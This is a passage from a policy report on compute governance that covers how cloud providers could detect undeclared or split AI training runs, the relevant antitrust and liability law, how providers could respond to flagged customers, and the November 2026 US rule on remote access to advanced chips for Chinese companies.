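| Pooled examples | Labelled readings from known jobs | No, but it improves classification | Low, if the data leave out customers |
| Common definitions | Units, assumptions and record formats | Not alone, but it makes records comparable | Low |
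| Direct exchange | Records of particular customers | Yes, among the providers that take part | High, because rivals see each other's business |
| Central body | The same records, sent to a regulator or independent organisation | Yes | Lower, if the body keeps them confidential |

Providers could most easily start by pooling examples, because the readings can come from test jobs that involve no customers. Pooling would help smaller cloud companies most, since they can't easily spare thousands of chips for tests.

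Common definitions are more urgent, because estimates for the same order can differ tenfold depending on the number format and utilisation each provider assumes. If one provider reports a likely value and another an upper bound, adding the two gives a figure of little use. A shared format might include the customer and its ultimate owner, the type and number of chips, the start and end dates, the estimated operations with an error margin, the kind of job, and the volume of data sent and received. Providers could report the hours as well as the number of chips, so that a regulator could redo the calculation.

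Providers could exchange records directly without a new institution. Seferis and Fist think some might do it voluntarily, using codes instead of customers' names. But if ten providers exchanged records with each other, they would need 45 channels, and each would learn a lot about its rivals' customers. A central body would need only ten channels. It could also track a customer's compute use over several years, and a government could inspect how it handled the data.

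The choice also depends on what triggers a report. To protect privacy, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers might report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would work when a customer makes a false declaration to a single provider, but not when a run is well divided among several, because no provider would see enough to become suspicious. Detecting structuring requires some routine comparison of jobs that look harmless, and a lower reporting limit would include more innocent customers in that comparison. As a compromise, providers could report only coded identifiers and totals, and the central body could ask for a name when a combined total reaches the threshold.

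### Finding a shared customer without showing the list

Providers could also look for shared customers without disclosing their full customer lists. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the others.

Suppose provider A has customers with the codes 10, 20 and 30, and provider B has customers with the codes 20, 50 and 60. One common version of the technique works like this:

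1. Each provider chooses a secret number. A chooses 3 and B chooses 5.
2. A raises each of its codes to the power of 3, divides the result by 107 and keeps the remainder. For example, 10³ is 1,000, which leaves a remainder of 37. B does the same with the power of 5.
3. The providers swap the masked lists, and each applies its own secret number to the other's list.
4. They compare the results. Any customer on both lists has the same number.

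| Provider | Customer code | After its own secret | After both secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 37 | 39 |
| A | 20 | 82 | **51** |
| A | 30 | 36 | 48 |
| B | 20 | 58 | **51** |
| B | 50 | 80 | 5 |
| B | 60 | 77 | 71 |

Customer 20 ends up as 51 on both lists because raising 20 to the power of 3 and then 5 gives the same result as raising it to the power of 5 and then 3. If B returns A's list in its original order, A can tell that the match is its second customer. A learns nothing useful about customers 50 and 60, because it sees only their masked numbers. With numbers this small, A could discover B's secret by trying every possibility, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent.

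The matching is exact, so it works only if both providers use the same code for the same company. Two subsidiaries with different codes would not match unless the providers compared the subsidiaries' owners instead, which is another reason for thorough KYC. A dishonest provider could also list a company that isn't its customer to find out whether a rival serves it. An independent body could deter this by checking the lists afterwards.

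A match also proves very little, since Anthropic and OpenAI openly rent from several providers and would match every time. Providers need to know how much compute the shared customer uses in total, and cryptographers have extended the technique to add up figures attached to the matches. But with only two providers, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. A safer design would reveal only whether the total had reached the threshold.

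### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law exists partly to stop rivals from sharing information such as which customers they serve and how much capacity they have left. A company that knows this about its competitors can raise its prices with less fear of losing business. This is a risk among compute providers because five companies own most of the world's AI compute.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers are automatically illegal, but since the Supreme Court's *Gypsum* decision in 1978, courts have judged exchanges of information by their likely effects, considering how concentrated the market is and how sensitive the information is. Recent, detailed figures on named companies are much riskier to share than old or combined ones. A scheme that covered only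 the largest customers, left out prices and kept the records with an independent body would therefore have a reasonable defence. An agreement by all providers to refuse to serve a flagged customer would be much riskier, because it could amount to a boycott.

There is little official guidance at the moment. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), were working on a new version in July 2026. Egan and Heim are somewhat encouraged by an earlier statement by the two agencies that a well-designed scheme for sharing information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But the agencies reasoned that such information is technical and very different from prices, output or business plans, and a record of how many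 chips a customer rents is much closer to business information.

Using an intermediary doesn't make an exchange lawful either. The Department of Justice has sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, over its use of competing landlords' confidential data. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the department has reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the case. It also quotes a department official advising companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go. A body that pools compute records would likewise need to ensure that nothing reached the providers' sales and pricing teams.

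Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about something much broader, an antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown of AI development. In September 2026 the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A second US official was more open, saying that enforcers need to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, as Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports. Comparing records to find split training runs wouldn't slow anyone's development, so it should be easier to defend. But officials who suspect the industry of trying to protect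 itself from competition might still be reluctant to consider it.

In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers both agreements and looser coordination between competitors. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat some exchanges of information as illegal without proof of any effect on the market, and list current and future capacity among the sensitive subjects. Companies can defend an exchange that restricts competition if it brings benefits that consumers share, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition in place.

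The closest European precedent is *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), in which the Court of Justice considered a register that lenders used to share information about borrowers. The court held that such a register does not generally restrict competition if the market isn't highly concentrated, lenders can't identify each other from it, and all lenders have access on equal terms. A compute register could meet the last two conditions with coded records and open membership. The first condition is harder to meet because the market for very large clusters is concentrated.

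A legal duty to report would remove much of the difficulty in both the US and Europe, because a provider that sends a record to a regulator under a statute has not made an agreement with a rival. The regulator could then match the records from different providers and keep the results.

### The protection that banks and security teams have

The US and EU have passed laws that let banks share suspicions with each other, but neither law covers compute providers. Section 314(b) of the Patriot Act shields US financial institutions from liability when they exchange information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, provided they have notified the Treasury. They may use the information only for limited purposes, such as reporting a suspicion or deciding whether to keep an account. From July 2027, the EU regulation will let banks form partnerships to share information, with supervisors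 checking each partnership before it starts.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies that share information on cyber threats legal protection, including from antitrust liability. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that the Act expired at the end of the 2025 fiscal year and that short extensions attached to spending bills have kept it in force since then. Bills to renew it until 2035 have support from both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked them because he wants to add a provision on free speech. The current extension runs out on 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

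Compute providers couldn't rely on the Act to look for split training runs, even if Congress renewed it. The Act protects the sharing of information about cyber threats, and an undeclared training run is not normally a cyber threat. It also expressly does not permit competitors to exchange customer lists. Providers would need a separate law, which could combine the limits on how shared information is used from banking law with the explicit antitrust protection from cybersecurity law.

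Such a law would need to stay in force for a long time. Michael Daniel, who heads an alliance of companies that share cyber threat information, told Roll Call that existing members have carried on much as before under the short extensions. But he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, and every compute provider in a scheme like this would be new to sharing.

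## What should happen when a customer's use does not match its declaration?

A mismatch can occur even when the customer has broken no rule. The classifier may be wrong, the customer may have changed its plans, or the customer may be training a model too small to trigger any legal duty. If one reservation in a hundred is used for a hidden training run, about three-quarters of flags could be false. A provider should therefore begin with steps that disrupt an innocent customer little and are easy to undo.

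A provider can act on a mismatch because the customer is renting the compute. A government can't easily recall a chip after export, but GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, a submission to the US Department of Commerce, points out that a provider can monitor and restrict rented compute at any stage.

### One flagged reservation

Suppose the customer that reserved 32,768 H100s for a chatbot has had them for a week. The classifier detects constant activity, regular communication among all the nodes and very little traffic to the internet. At 34% utilisation, the chips have performed about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and they will pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in another three or four days.

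If a customer crosses the EU's training threshold without having declared it, the provider has reason to ask questions quickly, but not to switch anything off. The EU allows training above the threshold and gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission, so a customer that crosses it on day eleven may still be complying.

The provider starts with an automatic recheck, which should use a different kind of evidence from the first check, because running the same classifier again would probably repeat any mistake. If power readings caused the flag, for example, the recheck can use network records.

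If the flag still stands, the provider asks the customer what it is using the chips for. Many cases should end here. The customer may be processing documents in bulk, or it may have postponed the chatbot and started fine-tuning. A customer that has broken no law should be able to correct its declaration without a penalty. Otherwise, cautious customers will declare every order as "possibly training", and the declarations will become useless.

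The next step is to ask the customer for evidence, which Heim and colleagues compare to a bank asking a client about a suspicious transaction. The customer might show that it trained several small models instead of one large one. If it admits to a large run, it could show that it reported the run by providing a copy of its notification to the Commission. Heim and colleagues also suggest asking for proof of notification before providing the chips, which would avoid some of these disputes.

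A person then reviews the case. If the customer's explanation still doesn't fit the observed use, the provider can limit capacity, report the customer to the authority or suspend service. The table shows what each step might cost an innocent customer, assuming $2 per chip-hour, or about $142 million for the whole reservation.

| Step | Cost to an innocent customer |
|---|---|
| Automatic recheck | Nothing it would notice |
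| Question | A few hours of staff time |
| Request for evidence | Perhaps days of engineers' time, and some disclosure of its plans |
| Human review | Uncertainty, while the service runs normally |
| Limit on capacity | At half capacity, about $0.8 million a day in unusable chips, plus lost users |
| Report to the authority | Legal fees, a possible investigation and worried investors |
| Suspension | About $1.6 million a day in unusable chips, with the chatbot offline |

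The figures for unusable chips assume that the provider keeps charging. It should stop, since it would otherwise earn money from its own mistakes.

Heim and colleagues suggest limiting capacity for suspicious workloads during an investigation, but this can hurt an honest customer more than a dishonest one. Halving the chips would roughly double the time left in a secret training run, a delay the developer could tolerate. A busy chatbot with half its chips would fail at peak hours, and some of its users would not come back. Refusing to supply extra chips is a better first limit because it doesn't disrupt the existing service.

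Suspending an account can also stop work that isn't under suspicion. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider in 2024 could cut off an account but could not block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. If a customer runs a chatbot and a suspicious job on the same machines, the provider may have to stop both.

### Continuous monitoring and spot checks

Heim and colleagues would use spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones. They compare spot checks to selective tax audits, in which the authority examines only some taxpayers but could examine any of them.

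A provider can calculate how likely its spot checks are to catch a violation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example about data-protection audits that works equally well for compute. Suppose a provider has 20 large reservations, checks eight at random each quarter, and recognises 80% of the undeclared training in the reservations it checks. The chance of catching a particular violation is 8/20 × 0.8, or 32%, in one round and 1 − 0.68³, or about 69%, over three rounds.

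The three-round figure is misleading for compute, however. A company that neglects its data protection will probably still be neglecting it next year, but a training run may be over in 90 days. A provider that checks quarterly would then have one chance to catch a mismatch, with a 32% probability of success. Weekly checks of the same kind would give it 12 chances and raise the probability to 99%, assuming that each check is independent of the others. If the classifier misses the same 20% of runs every time, the provider will never catch more than 80%.

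Continuous monitoring also works against customers who try to disguise training. In a simulated data centre, Kimpson and colleagues caught most disguised runs within a day. The most effective disguise they found was still undetected after a day about one time in seven. But it needed 93% more compute to produce an equally good model, so a 90-day run would take nearly six months on the same chips.

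For very large reservations, continuous monitoring seems clearly better than spot checks, because the provider already collects most of the readings and software can check them. Spot checks are still useful because a provider that asks only flagged customers for evidence can't learn how many training runs its classifier missed. Asking a few unflagged customers at random would let it estimate that number. Random requests would also make being asked for evidence less of an accusation.

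### When checks deter

A customer that cares only about money will follow a rule if breaking it doesn't pay:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

The penalty in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes the fine and the other losses that follow from being caught. For an AI developer, these might include losing access to its chips.

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by hiding a training run and skipping the safety tests, and would lose $100 million if caught. One quarterly spot check gives a 32% chance of catching it, for an expected loss of $32 million, so hiding the run pays. If continuous monitoring catches six runs in seven, the expected loss is about $86 million and hiding doesn't pay. Disguising the run with 93% more compute, at $2 per chip-hour, would also add about $132 million to the cost of the chatbot-sized order, more than the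 developer would gain. These losses and costs would not stop a developer that expected to gain billions by beating its rivals to a new model.

Wrong penalties weaken deterrence, because a customer gains less from honesty if it may be punished anyway. The condition then becomes:

(chance of being caught − chance of being wrongly penalised) × penalty > gain

If the provider wrongly penalised 3% of honest customers, the left side would fall from $86 million to $83 million. If it wrongly penalised 40%, the left side would fall to $46 million, and cheating would be profitable again. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* adds that large fines may discourage developers from joining a scheme at all. Better detection deters cheating without discouraging them, and fewer wrong penalties both deter cheating and make joining more attractive. A compute customer could avoid such a scheme by renting in a country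 without checks.

The inequality assumes a fixed rate of checking, but a provider may choose its rate. Suppose a check costs the provider $100,000 and always detects a violation if there is one, while a missed violation costs it $5 million. The provider then benefits from checking only if more than 2% of customers cheat. Given the gain and penalty above, customers benefit from cheating only if the provider checks fewer than half of them. In equilibrium, 2% of customers cheat and the provider checks 50%.

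If the government now doubles the penalty to $200 million, the provider needs to check only 25% to make cheating unattractive. It cuts back its checks, and 2% of customers still cheat. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies the same kind of game to auditing AI systems, calls this the "paradox of penalties" and notes that researchers have debated how well it holds in games that are repeated or have more players. Real companies don't calculate this neatly, but the paradox matters for compute because some providers have strong financial reasons not to check. A law that raised fines on developers but let providers decide how much to check might achieve little. Setting a minimum rate of checks, or penalising providers that neglect them, would avoid the problem.

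### What Microsoft did in 2025

Microsoft has publicly cut off a powerful customer without reading its data, although the case did not involve AI training. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported that a unit of the Israeli military was storing recordings of phone calls, obtained through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank, on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consulting firm. Microsoft's standard terms of service prohibit using its cloud for this kind of surveillance.

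In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's vice chair and president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees on 25 September that the company had disabled particular subscriptions and services for a unit within Israel's defence ministry. It kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel. Smith said Microsoft reviewed its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without accessing the ministry's content. The company found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

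The case supports the idea that a provider can act on business records alone, but those records didn't start the investigation. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* reports that, according to leaked documents, servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, although it was unclear how much of it belonged to the unit. A provider can easily see that a customer stores that much data, but it can't tell from the volume that the files are phone calls.

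Journalists also uncovered a case closer to AI training. According to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology, Shenzhen University used restricted Nvidia chips remotely through Amazon's cloud, and this came to light only when Reuters reporters searched Chinese procurement documents. The two cases suggest that a provider should have a way to receive outside tips and check them against its records. They don't show how often providers miss such cases, because a provider that quietly deals with a violation has little reason to publicise it.

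Microsoft cut off service to the Israeli military unit 50 days after the Guardian's article, which is more than half the length of a 90-day training run. The unit may have left by then. GeekWire, citing the Guardian, reports that it moved its data in early August and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the Guardian's request for comment. If the report is right, the unit mostly just changed suppliers.

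### Who should decide

The Microsoft case also shows why the people who manage a customer's account shouldn't review that customer's use. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* reports that several employees who helped manage projects with the unit had served in it or were still reservists. Most conflicts of interest will be more ordinary, such as a sales team whose bonus depends on the contract. The reviewer should come from outside the account team, and for the largest customers probably from outside the company.

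There is a good argument for letting providers make the final decision as well. They can act within hours and understand the readings. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could add conditions on AI development to their terms of service. However, a provider may compete with the customer or have a financial stake in it, which could distort the decision. A public authority is slower, but it has to give reasons, and courts can review what it does.

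The provider should handle everything up to human review. Where the law gives an authority the power, that authority should decide on suspension for breaking a public rule. Heim and colleagues don't settle who decides, but they list the prerequisites: formal rules on when a developer may use compute at a given scale, formal channels between providers and regulators, and a clear division of authority.

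Emergencies, such as a deployed model that is causing harm, need an exception. The provider could suspend service at once, but the suspension would lapse after, say, three days unless the authority confirmed it. A mistaken three-day suspension would cost the chatbot customer about $4.7 million in chip time it couldn't use, but an open-ended suspension could cost far more.

### Appeals

Heim and colleagues call for "a process for appeal and corrective action" but don't design one. A customer would need at least a written explanation of which readings didn't fit its declaration, a chance to answer before it loses capacity, and a review by someone who wasn't involved in the original decision. A deadline for deciding the appeal is as important as the hearing, because a chatbot company that wins after three months may no longer have any users. During the appeal, the provider should keep the chips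 reserved and let the customer retrieve its data and model weights.

Explaining the readings could teach a dishonest customer how to avoid the next flag. The provider can reduce this risk by describing the mismatch without revealing the classifier's exact limits, and by letting an independent expert examine the details it withholds.

The provider should normally tell the customer before it files a report. US law forbids banks from telling customers that they have been reported, since a warned criminal might move the money. Secrecy is less necessary for compute, because the billing and network records belong to the provider and the customer can't delete them. A warned customer could still move its work elsewhere, so the authority might sometimes need to ask the provider not to warn the customer.

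### Protection for honest mistakes

A provider that reports an innocent customer might face a claim for defamation or breach of confidence. If fear of such claims deters providers from reporting, the authority will hear only about the most obvious cases.

US law protects banks from liability to their customers when they report a suspected crime. One federal appeals court held in *Lopez v. First Union* (1997) that the bank must suspect the crime in good faith, but another held in *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999) that the law has no such requirement. Cloud companies already have a more limited protection when they report child sexual abuse material. They lose it if they engage in intentional misconduct or act with actual malice.

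Conditional legal protection for providers that report customers suits compute better than unconditional protection, which would let a provider damage a competitor by reporting it on flimsy evidence. The law could protect a provider that reports its readings accurately, gives their margin of error and has had a person review the case. It could withdraw the protection if the provider knew the report was false or didn't care whether it was true. Without the review requirement, a provider that could be fined for not reporting but risks nothing by reporting would report every flag, leaving the authority to sort out the false ones.

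Suspension should be treated separately from confidential reporting, because it does far more damage and any claim by the customer would usually be for breach of contract. A provider that suspends service on an authority's order should not have to compensate the customer, but an innocent customer should be able to seek compensation from the government.

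## What does the law require of providers today?

The law now requires some compute providers to identify their customers. Under a US rule from November 2026, data centres abroad must also track how many chips Chinese companies can use. None of the laws discussed here requires a provider to determine whether a job is training or inference. The table lists the main measures, including several that never took effect.

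| Measure | Status | Identify the customer? | Learn the purpose? | Measure the compute? | Classify the workload? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 13984 (2021) | No final rule by June 2026 | Foreign customers | No | No | No |
| US proposed IaaS rule (2024) | No final rule by June 2026 | Foreign customers and their owners | Only for large training runs | An estimate for those runs | Only a duty to report known training |
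| US guidance on training for Chinese companies (May 2025) | Guidance on existing law | Where the customer is based | Weapons or military intelligence | No | Only if the company knows of training |
| US interim final rule (2026) | In force since 19 November 2026 | Headquarters, parent company and owners | Only for an exemption | Chip capacity, not use | No |
| US Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | Depends on later rules | Depends on later rules | Depends on later rules | Depends on later rules |
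| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes | Yes | Whether capacity is enough for a very large model | Whether the customer intends to train one |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, EU AI Act | In force, except RAISE (January 2027) | No | No | No | No |
| China's law against telecom and online fraud | In force since December 2022 | Yes | No | No | No |

### From hacking to AI training

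The US government first took an interest in cloud customers because foreign hackers could rent American servers under false names and disappear before investigators traced them. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring US IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records such as payment details and IP addresses. The order also allowed Commerce to restrict accounts from particular people or countries. It did not mention the amount of compute, since an attacker may need only one cheap server.

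President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended the idea to AI. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, explain that the order directed the Commerce Department to propose a second duty for US providers, which was to report any foreign customer that used their services to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. At first, this covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

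Commerce combined the two duties in a proposed rule in January 2024. Every US IaaS provider would have needed a written procedure for identifying which customers were foreign and verifying them and their beneficial owners, and would have had to certify each year that the procedure was in place. A provider that knew a foreign customer was training a covered model would have had 15 days to report the training run, including its estimated number of operations, expected dates and accelerator type.

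Those reports would have been a form of compute accounting, but only for runs the provider already knew about. The proposal did not tell providers how to recognise an undeclared run, so a provider renting out bare-metal servers might have complied fully without reporting anything.

Commerce did not finish the rule while Biden was in office. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) described it as a proposal in December 2024. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which removed the basis for the training reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still have completed the part about customer identity. It had not done so by June 2026, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noted in *Issues in Science and Technology* that cloud providers had "no binding obligation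 to verify their customers". CNAS accepted that providers probably know a good deal about their largest customers, but did not consider this a substitute for a formal system of checks and reports.

### Guidance for companies with Chinese customers

After the revocation, the US government concentrated on corporate customers based in China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the Biden administration had issued in its last week. On the same day, BIS published guidance about chips used to train AI models for Chinese companies.

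The guidance warned exporters that they might need a licence to supply a foreign cloud company if they knew that it would use the chips to train models for a company based in China and that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A cloud company that already had the chips might also need a licence if it began such work. Under US export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and a company cannot escape the requirement by deliberately avoiding the facts. But a provider with no reason for suspicion did not have to monitor its customers' workloads.

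BIS added to these rules in January 2026, when it published conditions in the Federal Register for licences to sell certain AI chips to China. One is that the final recipient must run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese cloud company that buys chips under such a licence must therefore screen its remote users, but in June CNAS could find no such general duty on US cloud companies.

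In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep applying for licences when they supply subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had. That reprieve lasted less than six months for operators with large Chinese customers.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet is not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore legally rent one. The new rule addresses this by regulating the chip instead of the rental. A company needs a licence to export a chip, or to transfer it within a foreign country, if it knows the chip will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies a significant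 amount of compute.

BIS's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It covers customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, so it includes a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. The rule applies even if the data centre is in a friendly country.

The duty can fall on different companies at different times:

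1. Before a sale, the exporter has to consider whom the data centre will serve. If it knows that the data centre will give Chinese companies more compute than the limit, it needs a licence.
2. If the data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs the licence.
3. A data centre that was already serving them when BIS published the rule has 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027. Otherwise it faces restrictions on future exports.

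BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. It may also change, because it is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) stated in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. The licence requirement depends on where the chips go, so it can apply even if the data centre has no Chinese customers.

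### How much compute is "significant"?

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an H100 working in 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

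A chip runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but TPP is the same for both because it multiplies speed by bit length. TPP therefore avoids one of the main uncertainties in counting FLOP. About 760 H100s reach the limit, as do around 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which each have a TPP of about 36,000.

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives two examples of Chinese companies renting chips. The table compares these examples and the chatbot order used earlier with the limit.

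| Customer | Chips | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, in Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell chips (counted as B200s) | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent, through a Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |
| The chatbot order | 32,768 H100s | 520 million | 43 |

The chatbot order would need a licence only if the chips were abroad and the customer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of the covered places.

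The limit is low compared with the thresholds for training. At 34% utilisation, 760 H100s would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, a fifth of the EU's threshold. To reach 10²⁶ in that time, a customer would need about 50 times as many chips. Tan had suggested that BIS examine licence applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier models, which would have affected far fewer data centres. But BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and a company can run a capable model on far fewer chips than were needed to train it.

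The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites that operate as one, sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. An operator therefore can't stay below the limit just by dividing its Chinese customers' work between connected buildings. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

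It is less clear how to add up the compute of several small customers. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in the same building. Each has access to about 1.6 million TPP, but together they have nearly 16 million. The rule's introduction refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes compute for "companies". A cautious operator would add the customers together. Morrison Foerster also recommends that industry comment on the size of the limit and the method of adding up.

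### What a data centre must find out

The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", which includes looking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the covered places. A customer with a billing address in Singapore may have a parent company in Shenzhen, so checking the address is not enough. The rule also covers indirect access, so an operator that sells to a reseller needs to know whom the reseller serves.

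The data centre must then compare the chips available to those customers with the limit. For dedicated servers, it can use the order and the chips' specifications. The comparison will be harder for shared services, because a customer may use 50 chips one day and 1,000 the next.

The type of work doesn't affect the calculation. A Chinese company with 1,000 H100s is over the limit whether it trains a model, answers users' questions or leaves the chips idle. This is a change from the May 2025 guidance, under which it mattered whether the chips were training a model and what the model was for. BIS now relies on facts that a provider can establish from contracts and company records, so the provider can comply without a classifier.

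The one exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or videos on a social network. BIS exempts them because it considers them less of a threat to national security. To rely on the exemption, an operator has to know what the chips are doing. Power and network readings would probably be of limited help, because companies train recommender systems too, and recognising a training run would not show whether the exemption applies. Tan reports that ByteDance, which owns TikTok and runs large recommender systems, has also trained language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. If both kinds of work ran in the same building, the operator would probably have to depend on the customer's declaration, separate hardware or an inspection.

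### What the rule leaves unmeasured

The rule measures capacity, so an operator doesn't have to record how heavily or for how long a customer used its chips. An operator that complied could tell BIS that a customer had access to 5,000 H100s without knowing whether the customer had performed 10²³ operations or 10²⁵. That is reasonable for a rule meant to keep Chinese companies away from advanced chips, but the records would not show whether anyone had crossed a compute threshold.

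The definition of linked data centres also doesn't seem to cover unrelated providers that serve the same customer. The rule therefore addresses splitting within one operator's network, but not across competing companies.

The rule does not cover American, European or Japanese customers, however much they train, unless they have a covered parent company. It also seems not to cover data centres inside the United States. Tan explains that a chip sale between US companies within the country is not an export, so BIS has few powers over what happens to the chip afterwards.

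Morrison Foerster reports that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal. An operator that relied on the 2009 position may therefore want legal advice before it applies for a licence and describes its existing customers to BIS.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a broader solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access itself and therefore cover data centres inside the United States. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version on 12 January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026), and the Senate's version is S. 3519 (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill had not become law when BIS issued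 its own rule in November, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

The bill would not require any checks until BIS wrote regulations. Tan expects that providers would then have to verify that their buyers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed. Violations could bring civil and criminal penalties. Wise expects companies to need more thorough customer verification and documents for each transaction.

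Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June. It would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). It would not require providers to look for misuse.

### Should Chinese companies be able to rent the chips?

The main argument for restricting remote access is that it makes little sense for the US government to stop a Chinese company from buying a chip because of what it might train, but let it train the same model on a rented one. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted technology through foreign clouds. Supporters also expect restrictions to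 protect American AI companies from competitors and to give the US government more to bargain with.

Tan sets out several arguments on the other side. The first is that the problem may be small for any individual customer, since INF Tech's 2,300 chips are far fewer than it would need to train a new frontier model. This argument is weak because, at 34% utilisation in 16-bit numbers, 2,300 B200s would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about two months, and Tencent's 15,000 would pass 10²⁶ in just over three months.

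The risk of retaliation is a stronger objection. When the United States extended its export controls to Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths. The two governments then suspended both measures for a year. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the US defence industry needs, so it could respond to cloud restrictions in the same way.

Tan also warns that if the United States cuts off Chinese customers early, it gives up the threat of doing so later and encourages China to make its own chips. Checks would raise costs for foreign data centres, and some might switch to Chinese chips to avoid them. Chinese companies have few chips to spare for export now, so this is more of a long-term risk.

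Another objection is that renting to Chinese companies gives American intelligence agencies a chance to watch them. US surveillance law allows the government to collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies. But Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer data centres in other countries for this reason. If so, the companies of most interest to the agencies are the least likely to use data centres in the US.

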